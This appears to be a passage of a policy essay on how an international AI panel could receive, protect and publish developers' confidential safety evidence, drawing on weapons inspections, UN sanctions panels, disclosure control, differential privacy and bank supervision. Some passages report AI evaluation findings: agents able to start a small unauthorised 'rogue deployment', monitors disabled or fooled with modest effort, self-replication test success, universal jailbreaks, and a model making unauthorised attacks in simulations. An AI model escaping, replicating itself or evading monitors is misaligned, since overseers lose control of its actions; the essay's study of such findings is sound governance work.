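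The order's legal basis was doubtful. Letters of this kind are common, but they normally restrict sales to specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill to give BIS power over remote access had still not become law in November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. But a developer that receives such a letter will almost certainly comply before disputing it, as Anthropic did.

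If a UN group had been testing Mythos 5 on 12 June, its work would have stopped that day. The panel lists 38 of its 40 members under countries other than the United States, and the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Only members who were American citizens or permanent residents could have continued, and only if Anthropic had found a way to identify them.

Two steps could help a panel prepare for this to some extent, unless the US government wanted the panel to fail. First, the developer could ask BIS in advance for a licence or a written assurance that names the readers. The exemption for trusted partners shows that the department will consider such lists, though the partners it approved for Mythos 5 were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Second, the panel could finish and clear its notes in stages, so that it wouldn't lose months of work to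 a sudden order.

### What weapons inspectors learned

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Governments lent it many of its experts and paid them. In March 1999, Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence services had placed agents and listening equipment in the UN's teams for three years, without telling the commission, to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let the commission back in.

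In this case, the inspections' most powerful supporter did the spying. The commission's successor, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN staff, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but would not give them any in return. A panel could adopt both rules. A member paid by a government institute could stay out of the reading group, and no reader should brief her own government on what she has seen.

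Iraq tried to solve the problem by excluding inspectors by nationality. In November 1997 it expelled the Americans, and the UN withdrew nearly all the other inspectors rather than accept this. An AI panel could likewise refuse any file that some of its members may not read because of their nationality. That would be principled, but the panel would probably see very little, because it has no Security Council resolution behind it.

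The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a milder solution. A government receives the inspectors' names in advance and has 30 days to reject any of them, and it need not give a reason. Nuclear inspections work in a similar way, and the danger is that a government will reject too many inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A panel that allowed such objections should limit their number and name more candidates than it needs.

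The convention also has an annex on confidentiality, which is the closest thing to a ready-made rulebook for a panel:

- Staff see confidential information only if they need it for their work.
- They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.
- The organisation classifies documents by how much harm their disclosure could do.
- A special commission settles disputes over breaches between member states and the organisation.
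- The head of the organisation can punish staff who leak, and in serious cases can waive their immunity.

Under the annex, the organisation is also not liable for leaks by its staff. Governments accepted this when they joined, but an AI company might not, because it could claim only against an individual expert.

The treaty allows "managed access" on site. When one country has demanded an inspection of another, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. A developer could do much the same by hiding unrelated projects and letting the panel choose AI agents' logs at random.

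Nuclear experts have taken this idea furthest. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the part inside. In their system, called an information barrier, a detector measured the radiation, a shielded computer compared the results with agreed thresholds, and the inspectors saw only a red or green light. The partners demonstrated prototypes but never used them in real inspections. Part of the difficulty was proving to the owner that the equipment leaked nothing and to the inspectors that the owner hadn't rigged it.

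An information barrier for AI could report only whether a model scored above an agreed danger threshold, perhaps using the protected hardware proposed for tests of unreleased models. The panel would have to fix the threshold beforehand and ask only once. If it could keep changing the threshold, seven answers would be enough to work out any whole-number score from 0 to 100. A government told only that a model scored below the threshold also wouldn't know how far below it was, or whether the test was any good.

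### What protection a secretariat would need

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, each corresponding to a stronger class of attacker. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a separate set of levels for know-how that builds on those for weights.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What it takes to protect know-how |
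|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal classification of data, a programme against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on travel and communication |
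| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Still stricter separation of people, information and systems |

Each organisation has to choose its own level under the scheme, and a panel's choice depends on what its secretariat stores. Approved notes without attack methods might need level 3. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards would interest state hackers, which suggests level 4. The weights or a full training recipe could justify level 5.

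A UN panel could hardly reach level 4. Its members live all over the world and travel to meet, and no government's vetting would satisfy all the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without a government's help. Accepting that help would tie the panel to that government. Level 5 also takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on steps that an organisation must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. The current members' terms end in early 2029, quite possibly before such a building is ready.

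A developer shouldn't demand stronger security from the panel than it has itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers may already take the measures at the lower levels, which are below level 4. A company that protects its own methods at level 2 has a weak case for refusing a panel that offers level 3. It would have a better case if the panel kept several companies' secrets in one place, because a single break-in would yield more than an attack on any one developer.

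To protect know-how, RAND emphasises compartmentalisation, so that few people or machines hold the complete picture. A panel that followed this approach would assign different readers to each developer and have no shared archive. The evidence would stay with the developer or a safety institute, and the secretariat would keep only its questions, the record of who had read what, and the approved notes. Even these deserve level 3 protection, because notes comparing the weaknesses of five developers could be more useful to an attacker than any one company's file.

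## Reports with a confidential annex

Once a reading group has approved notes from a developer's files, the panel has to decide who else may see them. One option is to publish a main text with the conclusions and give the supporting evidence to named recipients in a confidential annex. A ministry that doubts a conclusion can then ask someone outside the panel who has seen the evidence. UN sanctions panels have used confidential annexes, but neither of the AI panels has rules for them.

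### How sanctions panels handle evidence

The UN Security Council relies on small groups of outside experts to find out who is breaking its sanctions. Kapoor (2024), in *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*, counted nine such groups in June 2024, most of them with five or six members. They visit the region, write to governments and companies, interview suspects, and report to a committee of all 15 Council members.

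No binding code sets the panels' standard of proof. One author whom Kapoor cites puts it close to "preponderance of evidence", meaning more likely than not. The UN's lawyers reportedly advise panels to support each allegation with two independent, verifiable sources, but it isn't clear that panels always do. In 2006 a Council working group recommended that panels identify their sources where possible and give the accused a right of reply.

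The *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024), from the UN panel on Libya, follows those recommendations and claims "the highest achievable standard of proof". Some of its footnotes read only "Confidential sources (Libyan officials)". An AI panel could easily do the same. A footnote such as "confidential source (developer's internal test records)" would show readers what kind of evidence supports a sentence without giving them access to the file.

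The two-source rule would be harder to copy. A developer's test results and its engineers' account of those results come from the same company, so they count as one source. The panel should label a finding based only on these as single-source unless a safety institute or another outsider has confirmed it.

Sanctions panels are a poor model for storing confidential material. Kapoor reports that some use systems so basic that sources may be unwilling to give them sensitive material, and that information is not passed systematically to the next panel. A 2015 international review of UN sanctions, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, was told that the experts generally could not receive confidential UN information such as political cables. Given that restriction, a developer's lawyer could reasonably ask why the company should trust UN experts with its secrets.

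### A leaked annex and a blocked report

In November 2020 the UN brought Libyan politicians together in Tunisia to choose an interim government. The Libya panel investigated claims of vote-buying there and put the details in a confidential annex. The news agency AFP saw an excerpt on 28 February 2021, more than two weeks before the public report came out, according to The North Africa Journal.

Libya's incoming government demanded that the panel publish its findings, as The New Arab reported in *Libya government urges UN experts to publish corruption claims*. The UN mission in Libya, UNSMIL, responded to the press reports by saying that the panel was independent of it, and urged parliament to hold its confidence vote on schedule. Parliament approved the government on 10 March. The UN published the report six days later. It stated that at least three participants had refused bribes. It did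 not name anyone, and the panel wrote that it "does not envisage any further reporting on the issue", according to Zaptia (2021), *UN withholds from publication LPDF bribery section of its report*.

In the Libya case, the leak spread the allegation before the vote, but the evidence stayed confidential, so the public couldn't judge the allegation and anyone accused couldn't answer it properly. The same panel's latest report also leaked. On 31 March 2026, Alwasat's *UN Panel of Experts* (2026) quoted a draft, seven weeks before Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) covered the report's presentation to the Council.

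Governments can also stop a report altogether, because the Council publishes only by consensus. In August 2018 Russia blocked a report on North Korea because it disagreed with some of the findings, though journalists had already seen the text (AFP, *Russia blocks publication of UN report critical of N. Korea*, 2018). The panel then amended the report, and diplomats told The Moscow Times (2018) that it had done so under Russian pressure. The United States refused to release the amended version, and its ambassador called the changes "a stain" on the experts' work (Lederer, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*, 2018). At the end of October the Council still had not agreed to publish (Security Council Report, *November 2018 Monthly Forecast*, 2018).

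Rwanda had less power in 2012, when experts accused it of arming rebels in Congo. The Council withheld the findings at first but decided on 26 June to publish them, according to Agenzia Fides' *Controversy for the publication of a UN report*. Kapoor points out that Rwanda had no Council seat from which to block publication. The United States, Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and the EU suspended aid to Rwanda.

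The UN doesn't approve the AI panel's findings, so no government can currently block them by withholding approval. An annex could accidentally give governments a veto if they received the whole report in advance and asked for time to "consider" it. The panel should set the publication date before it sends anyone the annex.

### From draft to release

Each conclusion in the public text should have a number that refers to a passage in the annex. Recipients can then check the report sentence by sentence, and a conclusion without a number will be easy to spot.

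The writers should classify each paragraph separately, as American officials do with secret documents. Otherwise a whole chapter can end up in the annex because of one secret figure. Each label should state the reason for secrecy (trade secret or hazard), who applied it, and the date or event that ends the restriction. Translators need the labels too. The North Africa Journal noted that a French version of the Libya report attributed the bribe offers to at least three politicians or businessmen running for prime minister.

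After prepublication review, the panel delivers the annex. It could give each recipient a copy with slightly different wording, so that a leaked quotation could be traced to its source. This deters careless leakers, but someone who paraphrases would not be caught. Having recipients read the annex in a reading room is safer than sending it out, because a copy in a ministry's files would lose the UN's legal protection and might fall under the country's public records laws.

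The secretariat could store the commercial evidence and leave anything hazardous with a safety institute. Commercial passages should become public on a fixed date unless the developer shows that they still have value. Hazardous passages should stay secret for as long as the readers' agreements require. The Libya panel set no date for releasing its bribery annex, so nobody knows whether or when it will become public.

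### Who receives the annex

Suppose five people in each receiving government read the annex, and whether one of them leaks it doesn't affect whether the others do. The table shows the chance of at least one leak within a year for two invented levels of risk per reader.

| Recipients | Readers | Each reader's risk is 1% | Each reader's risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 193 UN member states | 965 | almost 100% | 62% |
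| Ten states with a safety institute | 50 | 39% | 5% |
| An oversight group | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| The next panel's reading group | 5, after the handover | 5% | 0.5% |

Sending the annex to every member state is the fairest option, and countries that host no developer have the most to gain from it. But an annex sent to 193 governments would probably leak within a year, even if its readers were very reliable. The panel should therefore include only what it would be willing to make public, in which case it might as well publish the annex.

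States with a safety institute could do more with the evidence, since their staff can repeat a test. But those states might pass it to their own companies, and the other 180 or so governments would resent the arrangement.

An oversight group would say publicly only whether the annex supports the report's conclusions. Other governments would still have to trust the group's members, but these would be different people from those who wrote the report. The panel's successors would also need the annex. For example, members who take over in 2029 would need it to tell whether a developer had fixed a problem found in 2027.

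The oversight group and the successors are probably enough for commercial evidence. A panel can't judge how large the risk is from the sanctions cases, because annexes that stay secret don't make the news.

### Reporting a danger without explaining how to cause it

Hazardous information needs its own annex, with different recipients. They should be people who can fix the problem or test the fix. This group may include engineers at a rival company and exclude most governments.

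Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) published a finding of this kind after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, when they confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) gives the finding in under two pages. It describes how the team took its own samples, kept them under guard, had designated laboratories analyse them and compared them with British samples. It reports that the chemical was very pure, but its name and structure appear only in a classified report for member states. In a second summary that year, the OPCW said it could not establish whether samples from two poisonings came from the same batch.

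Readers therefore got the conclusion, some reasons to believe it and a limit on what it proved. Russia still complained, in a statement that the United Nations (2018) circulated, that London had hidden even the chemical's name from the public. Russia's foreign minister then claimed that a laboratory had found traces of a different agent. To rebut this, the OPCW had to reveal that the substance came from a control sample its own laboratory had prepared, according to a statement quoted in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). It still withheld the laboratories' full reports, even from member states, to avoid identifying the laboratories. An AI panel should expect someone to quote its annex selectively, and should reserve the right to publish enough to correct them.

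A flaw in a hotel door lock makes a harmless example of what to publish. The public text could state that:

- an untrained person can open one common type of lock within minutes
- about a fifth of hotel rooms have it
- the panel is highly confident, because two teams working separately opened 47 of 50 locks
- the maker has a repair, which hotels should request

A hotel owner who reads the public report learns that the danger exists, how serious it is, how sure the panel is and what to do about it. The confidential annex describes which tool to use, where to apply it and how to move it.

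For an AI model, the public text could state that people without technical skill can defeat its safeguards, that the model's answers would meaningfully help someone cause serious harm, and that two teams reproduced the result. It would leave out the prompts, the language they were written in and the number of steps. Even this could help attackers, who have more reason to look for a weakness they know exists. Saying that the safeguards can be defeated "within minutes" would also hint at a simple trick. The panel should therefore warn the developer first and publish once the weakness is repaired or a short deadline passes, whichever comes sooner.

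### Prepublication review

The developer needs a right to request deletions so that it can protect its trade secrets. A neutral officer, perhaps from a safety institute, needs the same right. The officer can look for hazards that the developer missed and should also check the developer's own claims of hazard. Donors and other governments don't need this right.

A panel should move a passage to the confidential annex only to protect trade secrets or personal data, or to withhold hazardous information. Damage to a company's reputation should not be a reason to move it. Each request to move a passage should identify the passage, state the ground and offer a replacement that keeps the meaning, such as a rounded figure or a total across companies.

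A deadline matters because a long enough delay works like a veto. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya gave its 299-page report to the committee on 12 November 2024. The committee considered it 23 days later, and the UN issued it on 13 December. Three weeks should be plenty for a developer that has to read only the passages based on its own evidence. If it hasn't objected by then, the panel should treat the text as cleared.

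The neutral officer would settle disputes within a week, and the developer would have to agree to this arrangement before sharing anything. In doubtful cases, the officer could favour deleting hazardous information and rewording trade secrets.

A developer can correct facts in the panel's draft but cannot veto its findings. Suppose the draft states that a model helped with 12 of 40 dangerous tasks and that its safeguards are too weak for release. If the developer's records show 44 tasks, the panel corrects the number. If the draft describes a task in dangerous detail, the panel moves the description to the confidential annex. If the developer disagrees that the safeguards are too weak, the panel keeps the sentence and prints the developer's reply. Brundage and colleagues want the same division in audits of companies, which would have structured chances to correct errors but no undue influence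 on conclusions.

A company's reply needs a length limit. The armed forces that control eastern Libya answered one of the Libya panel's reports with eight volumes totalling 556 pages. Companies should also be able to ask for corrections after publication. Governments consulted for the 2015 review wanted a way to update the record at that stage, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

Formal independence will not protect a panel from pressure to change its text. No government can compel a sanctions panel to do so, but a specialist told Kapoor that pressure to soften or strengthen claims is common. Developers could likewise press an AI science panel for changes of emphasis that fall outside the permitted grounds, as OpenAI's comments did when METR and Redwood drafted their report. The AI panel could publish every comment that led to a change, after removing any secrets.

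### The deletion log

A deletion log at the back of the public report would tell readers what the review removed. An invented one might look like this:

| Chapter | Ground | Words cut | Requested by | Would a reader conclude something different with the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Hazard | about 300 | Neutral officer | No |
| Cyber tests | Trade secret | about 100 | Developer | No, but with more confidence |
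| Incidents | Trade secret | about 600 | Developer | Yes, the public evidence alone suggests a lower risk |

The last column matters most. The reading group should fill it in without the developer's help, and the oversight group, which has both versions, should check it. A minister who sees the "yes" in the third row can tell that the panel's conclusion about incidents rests mainly on evidence she can't see. If the review would remove the conclusion, the panel should state that it cannot publish one, because a chapter that kept only the reassuring evidence would mislead people.

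The log should also give the number of requests the officer refused. If a developer asked for 80 deletions and got five, readers would learn something about its attitude to disclosure. Publishing the number may also discourage developers from making requests that the officer would refuse.

Word counts in the log should be rounded. For the worst hazards, the log should give only a total for the whole report, because an entry showing that a working attack fits into 40 words would help an attacker. The log won't include sentences that the writers left out because they expected an objection. The oversight group could look for these by comparing the annex with both the first draft and the final draft.

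## Publishing grouped and anonymous results

A confidential annex keeps the evidence from most readers. A panel could instead publish the figures after combining several companies' numbers or removing the companies' names. Statistics offices have long done this with business surveys, under rules they call disclosure control. But a business survey may cover thousands of firms, while only about half a dozen developers train the most capable AI models.

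### Why taking the names off is not enough

If a table lists last year's safety incidents at five developers, labelled A to E, there are 120 ways to match the names to the rows. Each company recognises its own row, which leaves it with 24 possibilities. If two of the others have already published their counts, only two remain, and a rumour could settle which is right.

Other columns make the matching easier. If the table gives each model's release month, anyone can look up who released a model that month. Developers also publish test scores at launch, so a score that matches a published one can identify a row.

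Publishing only a total removes the individual rows, but a company can still subtract its own figure from it. *Producing Safe Tables*, a guide to software that statistics offices use, explains that a competitor can therefore estimate the other companies' figures better than an outsider can. Comparing two totals can also reveal a single company's figure, as comparing two remote queries can. If a panel reported 192 incidents at five developers and 172 at the four American ones, readers could work out that the fifth had 20.

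### Three rules for totals

Statisticians mainly use three rules to decide whether a total is safe to publish. Linehan and Dineen list all three for Ireland's statistics office in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*. In the formulas below, X is the total, N is the number of contributors, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ the second largest, and so on.

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors, m:

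N ≥ m.

The minimum number of contributors is often three, because with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. British law on business surveys also bars officials from revealing the exact number of contributors if there are fewer than five, according to the Government Analysis Function's guidance, *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026).

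The dominance rule blocks a total if the n largest contributors supply more than k percent of it:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X.

Common values are n = 3 and k = 70. With these values, no total based on four developers' figures could pass, because the three largest figures always make up at least 75% of it. With five developers, a total can pass only if their figures are fairly similar.

The p-percent rule measures the risk more directly. The company best placed to work out the largest figure is normally the second largest, which subtracts its own figure from the total. Its estimate, X − x₂, is too high by whatever the remaining companies contributed. The panel may publish the total only if that error is at least p percent of the largest figure:

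X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁.

With p = 10, two sets of incident counts give opposite results.

| Incidents at each developer | Total | Left after the two largest | Limit (10% of the largest) | Publish the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 20, 8, 4 | 192 | 32 | 10 | Yes |
| 100, 60, 5 | 165 | 5 | 10 | No |

In the first case, the company with 60 incidents can conclude only that the leader had at most 132. In the second, it knows that the leader had at most 105, which is within 5% of the true number. The dominance rule with n = 3 and k = 70 would have blocked both totals, including the first, where three companies account for 180 of the 192 incidents. A panel would probably do better with the p-percent rule.

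The panel would have to apply the rule after subtracting any figures that are already public. If the company with 20 incidents has published its count, its rivals can subtract that too, leaving 12 of the 32. If the company with 8 has also published its count, only 4 are left and the panel should not publish the total. Two companies that share their counts with each other can do the same subtraction. An average is no safer than a total when readers know how many companies took part, because they can multiply the average by that number to get the total.

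### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy is a way to publish a slightly wrong number on purpose. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Let M be a calculation with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in only one contributor's data. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

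The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much any result can reveal about one contributor. At ε = 1, changing one contributor's data can make a result at most e^ε (about 2.7) times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a panel wants to publish how many of six developers have a model above some danger threshold. The usual method is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution to the count. One developer's answer can change the count by at most 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. With ε = 1 that is about 1.4, which is large for a count that can only be between 0 and 6.

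The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−εt). If the panel rounds the result to a whole number, it publishes the correct count only 39% of the time. There is a 30% chance that it reports at least one developer over the threshold when there are none, and the same chance that it reports none when there is exactly one. A government may mainly want to know whether any developer has crossed the threshold.

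Adding less noise makes the count more accurate but weakens the protection. With ε = 5, the rounded count is right 92% of the time, but the factor of 2.7 rises to 148, which guarantees little secrecy. Repeated publication also weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. Four quarterly counts with ε = 1 each amount to ε = 4 over the year, a factor of about 55.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* treat the greater effect of noise on small groups as a hazard. Differential privacy works well for large groups. If 20,000 of a million chatbot conversations are about medicine, noise of 1.4 conversations barely changes the 2% share. Protecting users with up to 50 conversations each would raise the noise to about 71 conversations, and the share would still round to 2.0%.

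But that noise protects the users, not the developer. Readers would still learn that 2% of this developer's conversations were about medicine. To hide the developer as well, the panel would have to merge data from different companies, and there are still only about six of them.

### What Clio does with a million conversations

Anthropic already publishes grouped findings about its users through a system called Clio, which summarises conversations with its Claude models so that staff don't have to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

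1. A model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations on similar topics.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each group that is left, again without private details.
5. Another check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

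*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too small a group.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the groups Clio produced contained private data. These are good results, but they come from Anthropic's own tests. Clio doesn't guarantee differential privacy, which is difficult to apply to free-text summaries, so the evidence that it protects privacy is limited to the attacks people have tried on it.

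A panel could ask several developers to run the same program with the same list of topics and then add up the counts. Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, so computing would not be an obstacle. Competition might be an obstacle, because rivals could learn about a company's customers from usage data, as Tamkin and colleagues also note. Their study covered a million conversations but left out business customers.

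Such a count would show common uses and differences between groups of users. For example, conversations in Japanese are more likely to be about care for the elderly. It can also reveal misuse spread over many accounts. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which nobody could have seen in a single conversation. Clio is much less suited to finding a lone user who wants help with a pathogen. That user's conversation would probably end up in a group too small to pass step 3, unless Clio put it in a larger group of more harmless conversations.

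### The UK's report on unnamed models

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is probably the closest existing example of what a panel might publish. It came out in December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). Until then, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies (AI Security Institute, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*).

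The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Many of its charts show the best score so far at each date, and none labels a model or a company. The institute wanted to show trends and not to compare developers. Among its conclusions:

- The length of cyber task that models can complete unaided doubles about every eight months.
- On average, models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
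- The best success rate on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.
- Testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they tested.

The panel can state any of these conclusions without naming a developer. A minister planning for AI-assisted hacking cares much more about how well the best model can hack than about who made it.

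Anonymity removes more useful information from the findings on safeguards. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the institute's experts needed 10 minutes to get one to answer dangerous questions about biology and more than 7 hours for the other. They attribute such gaps mostly to how much effort companies put into safeguards. Readers can't find out which company's model took 10 minutes, whether the company has since fixed it, or whether their own hospital uses it. The institute also withheld the details of its most hazardous tests, so readers can't repeat them.

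The anonymity is weaker than it looks in places. The lines showing the best score so far rise on the release date of each record-setting model. Release dates are public, so an informed reader can often narrow a rise down to one or two models. The report also mentions defences developed by OpenAI and Anthropic just before it compares the two safeguards, which encourages readers to guess whose they are. A wrong guess would unfairly harm a company, which couldn't easily correct the mistake without publishing its own results.

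The AI Security Institute planned regular editions but apparently hasn't published a second. It has since become more willing to name models. In a September 2026 post, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. So at least one developer has continued to work with an institute that published an unflattering result about a named model.

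### METR's report on four companies

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced a plan to assess AI companies separately and then combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. The first public assessment came out in May 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how the companies use AI agents in their own work. Some of the evidence came from incidents the companies had reported to METR privately.

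METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the four companies but gives its main conclusions for all four together. Agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A legislator can use this finding to argue for rules that cover every developer. It is less useful to a company's board, which can't tell from the summary whether its own agents are better or worse than the other companies'.

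The summary also describes the companies' monitoring systems as of "variable quality", without ranking them. It discusses only Anthropic's individually, because of METR's embedded assessment there, in which the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost at once if it had also monitored the researcher's notes. Anthropic gave the deepest access, yet it is the only company the summary names when describing a weakness. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to give less access. A panel could reduce this problem by stating how much access each company gave, so that readers don't mistake a lack of criticism for a clean record.

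### Other ways to word a finding

How a panel words a finding matters as much as how it calculates the result. In an invented example, six developers' models complete 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 48% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the panel considers any score above 20% dangerous.

| Form | What the panel would publish | What it gives away | What a government can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | "10% on average" | Little, except that each company can work out the average of the other five | Almost nothing, and it may wrongly relax |
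| Range | "Between 2% and 48%" | The exact highest score, though not whose it is | See how serious the worst case is, but not how common |
| Ordered categories | "Five low, one high" | How many developers are above the threshold | Judge how widespread the problem is |
| "At least one" | "At least one developer's model is above the threshold" | The least, since it could be one developer or all six | Justify a rule for everyone, but not act against one company |
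| Delayed release | All six scores with names, a year later | Everything, but when it is worth less to rivals | Check past warnings, too late to prevent harm |

Grouping developers into categories doesn't conceal their individual results if all six fall into the same category. The UK institute's finding about universal jailbreaks has this problem, because it applies to every model tested, whichever models those were.

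The wording "at least one developer" puts all six under suspicion, even though it sounds very safe. The five with low scores then have a good reason to announce that the panel didn't mean them, and once all five have done so, everyone knows which developer it did mean. A panel that wants to use this wording should get the companies to agree beforehand not to comment on their own results, though some of the careful ones may well refuse.

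Published assessments often refer to groups of companies without naming them. For example, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) states that "multiple AI companies" added safeguards in 2025 after tests for biological misuse were inconclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced such measures themselves, so omitting the names hid little. But readers can't tell whether the remaining companies had run the tests and got reassuring results or had never run them.

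Delaying publication works best for commercial information. The Government Analysis Function notes that recent business data may be highly valuable to competitors. In AI this value probably fades fast, since AISI found that open models match closed ones on cyber tasks within months. A panel could therefore publish many named scores after a year without doing much commercial damage. But by then the developer may have replaced the model, and a warning about it would come too late.

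### When the outlier is the finding

A panel on AI risk may care about one developer more than all the others combined, and an average can hide that developer. In the example above, the average of 10% is half the danger threshold, although one model is far above the threshold. According to the Government Analysis Function, statisticians should have no interest in an individual person or business except to tell one from another. That principle is sensible for a survey of shops but may not suit a panel on AI risk.

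Average safeguard results mislead in the same way. The mean of 10 minutes and 7 hours is more than three and a half hours, but an attacker uses the model whose safeguards can be broken in 10 minutes. The panel should therefore report the weakest result alongside any average.

The rules for totals make this worse. If five developers had 20 incidents each, the total of 100 would pass the p-percent rule, because subtracting the two largest counts leaves 60 incidents and the rule requires at least 2. If the counts were 100, 2, 2, 2 and 1, the same subtraction would leave only 5 where the rule requires 10, and the panel couldn't publish the total of 107. The rule blocks publication because one company had so many more incidents than the rest. If the panel had published the total every previous year, attentive readers would also infer from a blank that something had changed.

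A panel could deal with this by agreeing on an exception before any developer shares its data. Results below the danger threshold would stay grouped. If a result were above it, the panel would tell the developer, give it a fixed time to respond and then publish the result separately. The panel would name the company if governments or customers needed the name to protect themselves, but would still leave out hazardous details.

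Developers that expect a bad result might not join on these terms. The panel might settle for a weaker exception that lets it publish the highest score without naming the developer. Readers would still have learned about the 48%.

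## How bank supervisors share confidential data across borders

Twice a year, an international committee of bank supervisors publishes conclusions about the world's largest banks, drawn from confidential records. Some of these supervisors also share confidential data on named banks with one another. Both arrangements have run for more than a decade, so they show what an AI panel would need to do the same.

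### Why each supervisor needs the others

A bank's failure can do much of its damage abroad. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, about 300,000 people in Britain had savings in its online accounts, although Iceland's regulator was mainly responsible for supervising the bank.

Risk can also build up across several banks without any one supervisor noticing. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, gave an example in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (2023). In the mid-2000s, large banks bought highly rated securities and insured them with a few specialist insurers. The trade looked risk-free, so most reports to senior managers left it out. Officials at two American agencies compared notes and made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer,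 and Hsu called the totals "eye-opening".

Suppose three banks in three countries each have $4 billion of cover from an insurer that can pay out only $6 billion. Each supervisor sees a claim the insurer could meet, but a table combining the supervisors' data would show that the claims total $12 billion. An AI panel could draw up a similar table, listing developers in the rows and ways to bypass safeguards in the columns, to show which weaknesses are limited to one company and which affect nearly everyone who uses AI.

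### The International Data Hub

After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, supervisors in several countries struggled to find out which of their banks had claims on the same firms. They began pooling lists of each bank's 20 largest exposures to each of three kinds of counterparty: banks, other financial institutions and other companies. *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* (Tissot and Bese Goksu, 2017) traces this project from late 2008 to March 2013, when the International Data Hub took it over.

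The Hub is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is based in Basel and owned by central banks. (The American export-control bureau, also abbreviated BIS, is unrelated.) The G20 governments asked for better data in 2009, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, designed the reporting forms. The forms apply mainly to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The planned dates come from the FSB's *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011).

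| Phase | What each bank reports | Planned start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its 50 largest credit exposures, and its total exposures by country and sector | End of 2012 | Began in March 2013 |
| 2 | Its largest sources of funding | End of 2013 | Introduced in 2014 and 2015 |
| 3 | Its whole balance sheet, by country, sector, instrument, currency and maturity | End of 2014 | Still to come in mid-2017 |

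The forms also became shorter. The FSB had proposed that banks list their 50 largest providers of funding, but Tracy (2016), in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*, describes the eventual requirement as "top 20 + 20".

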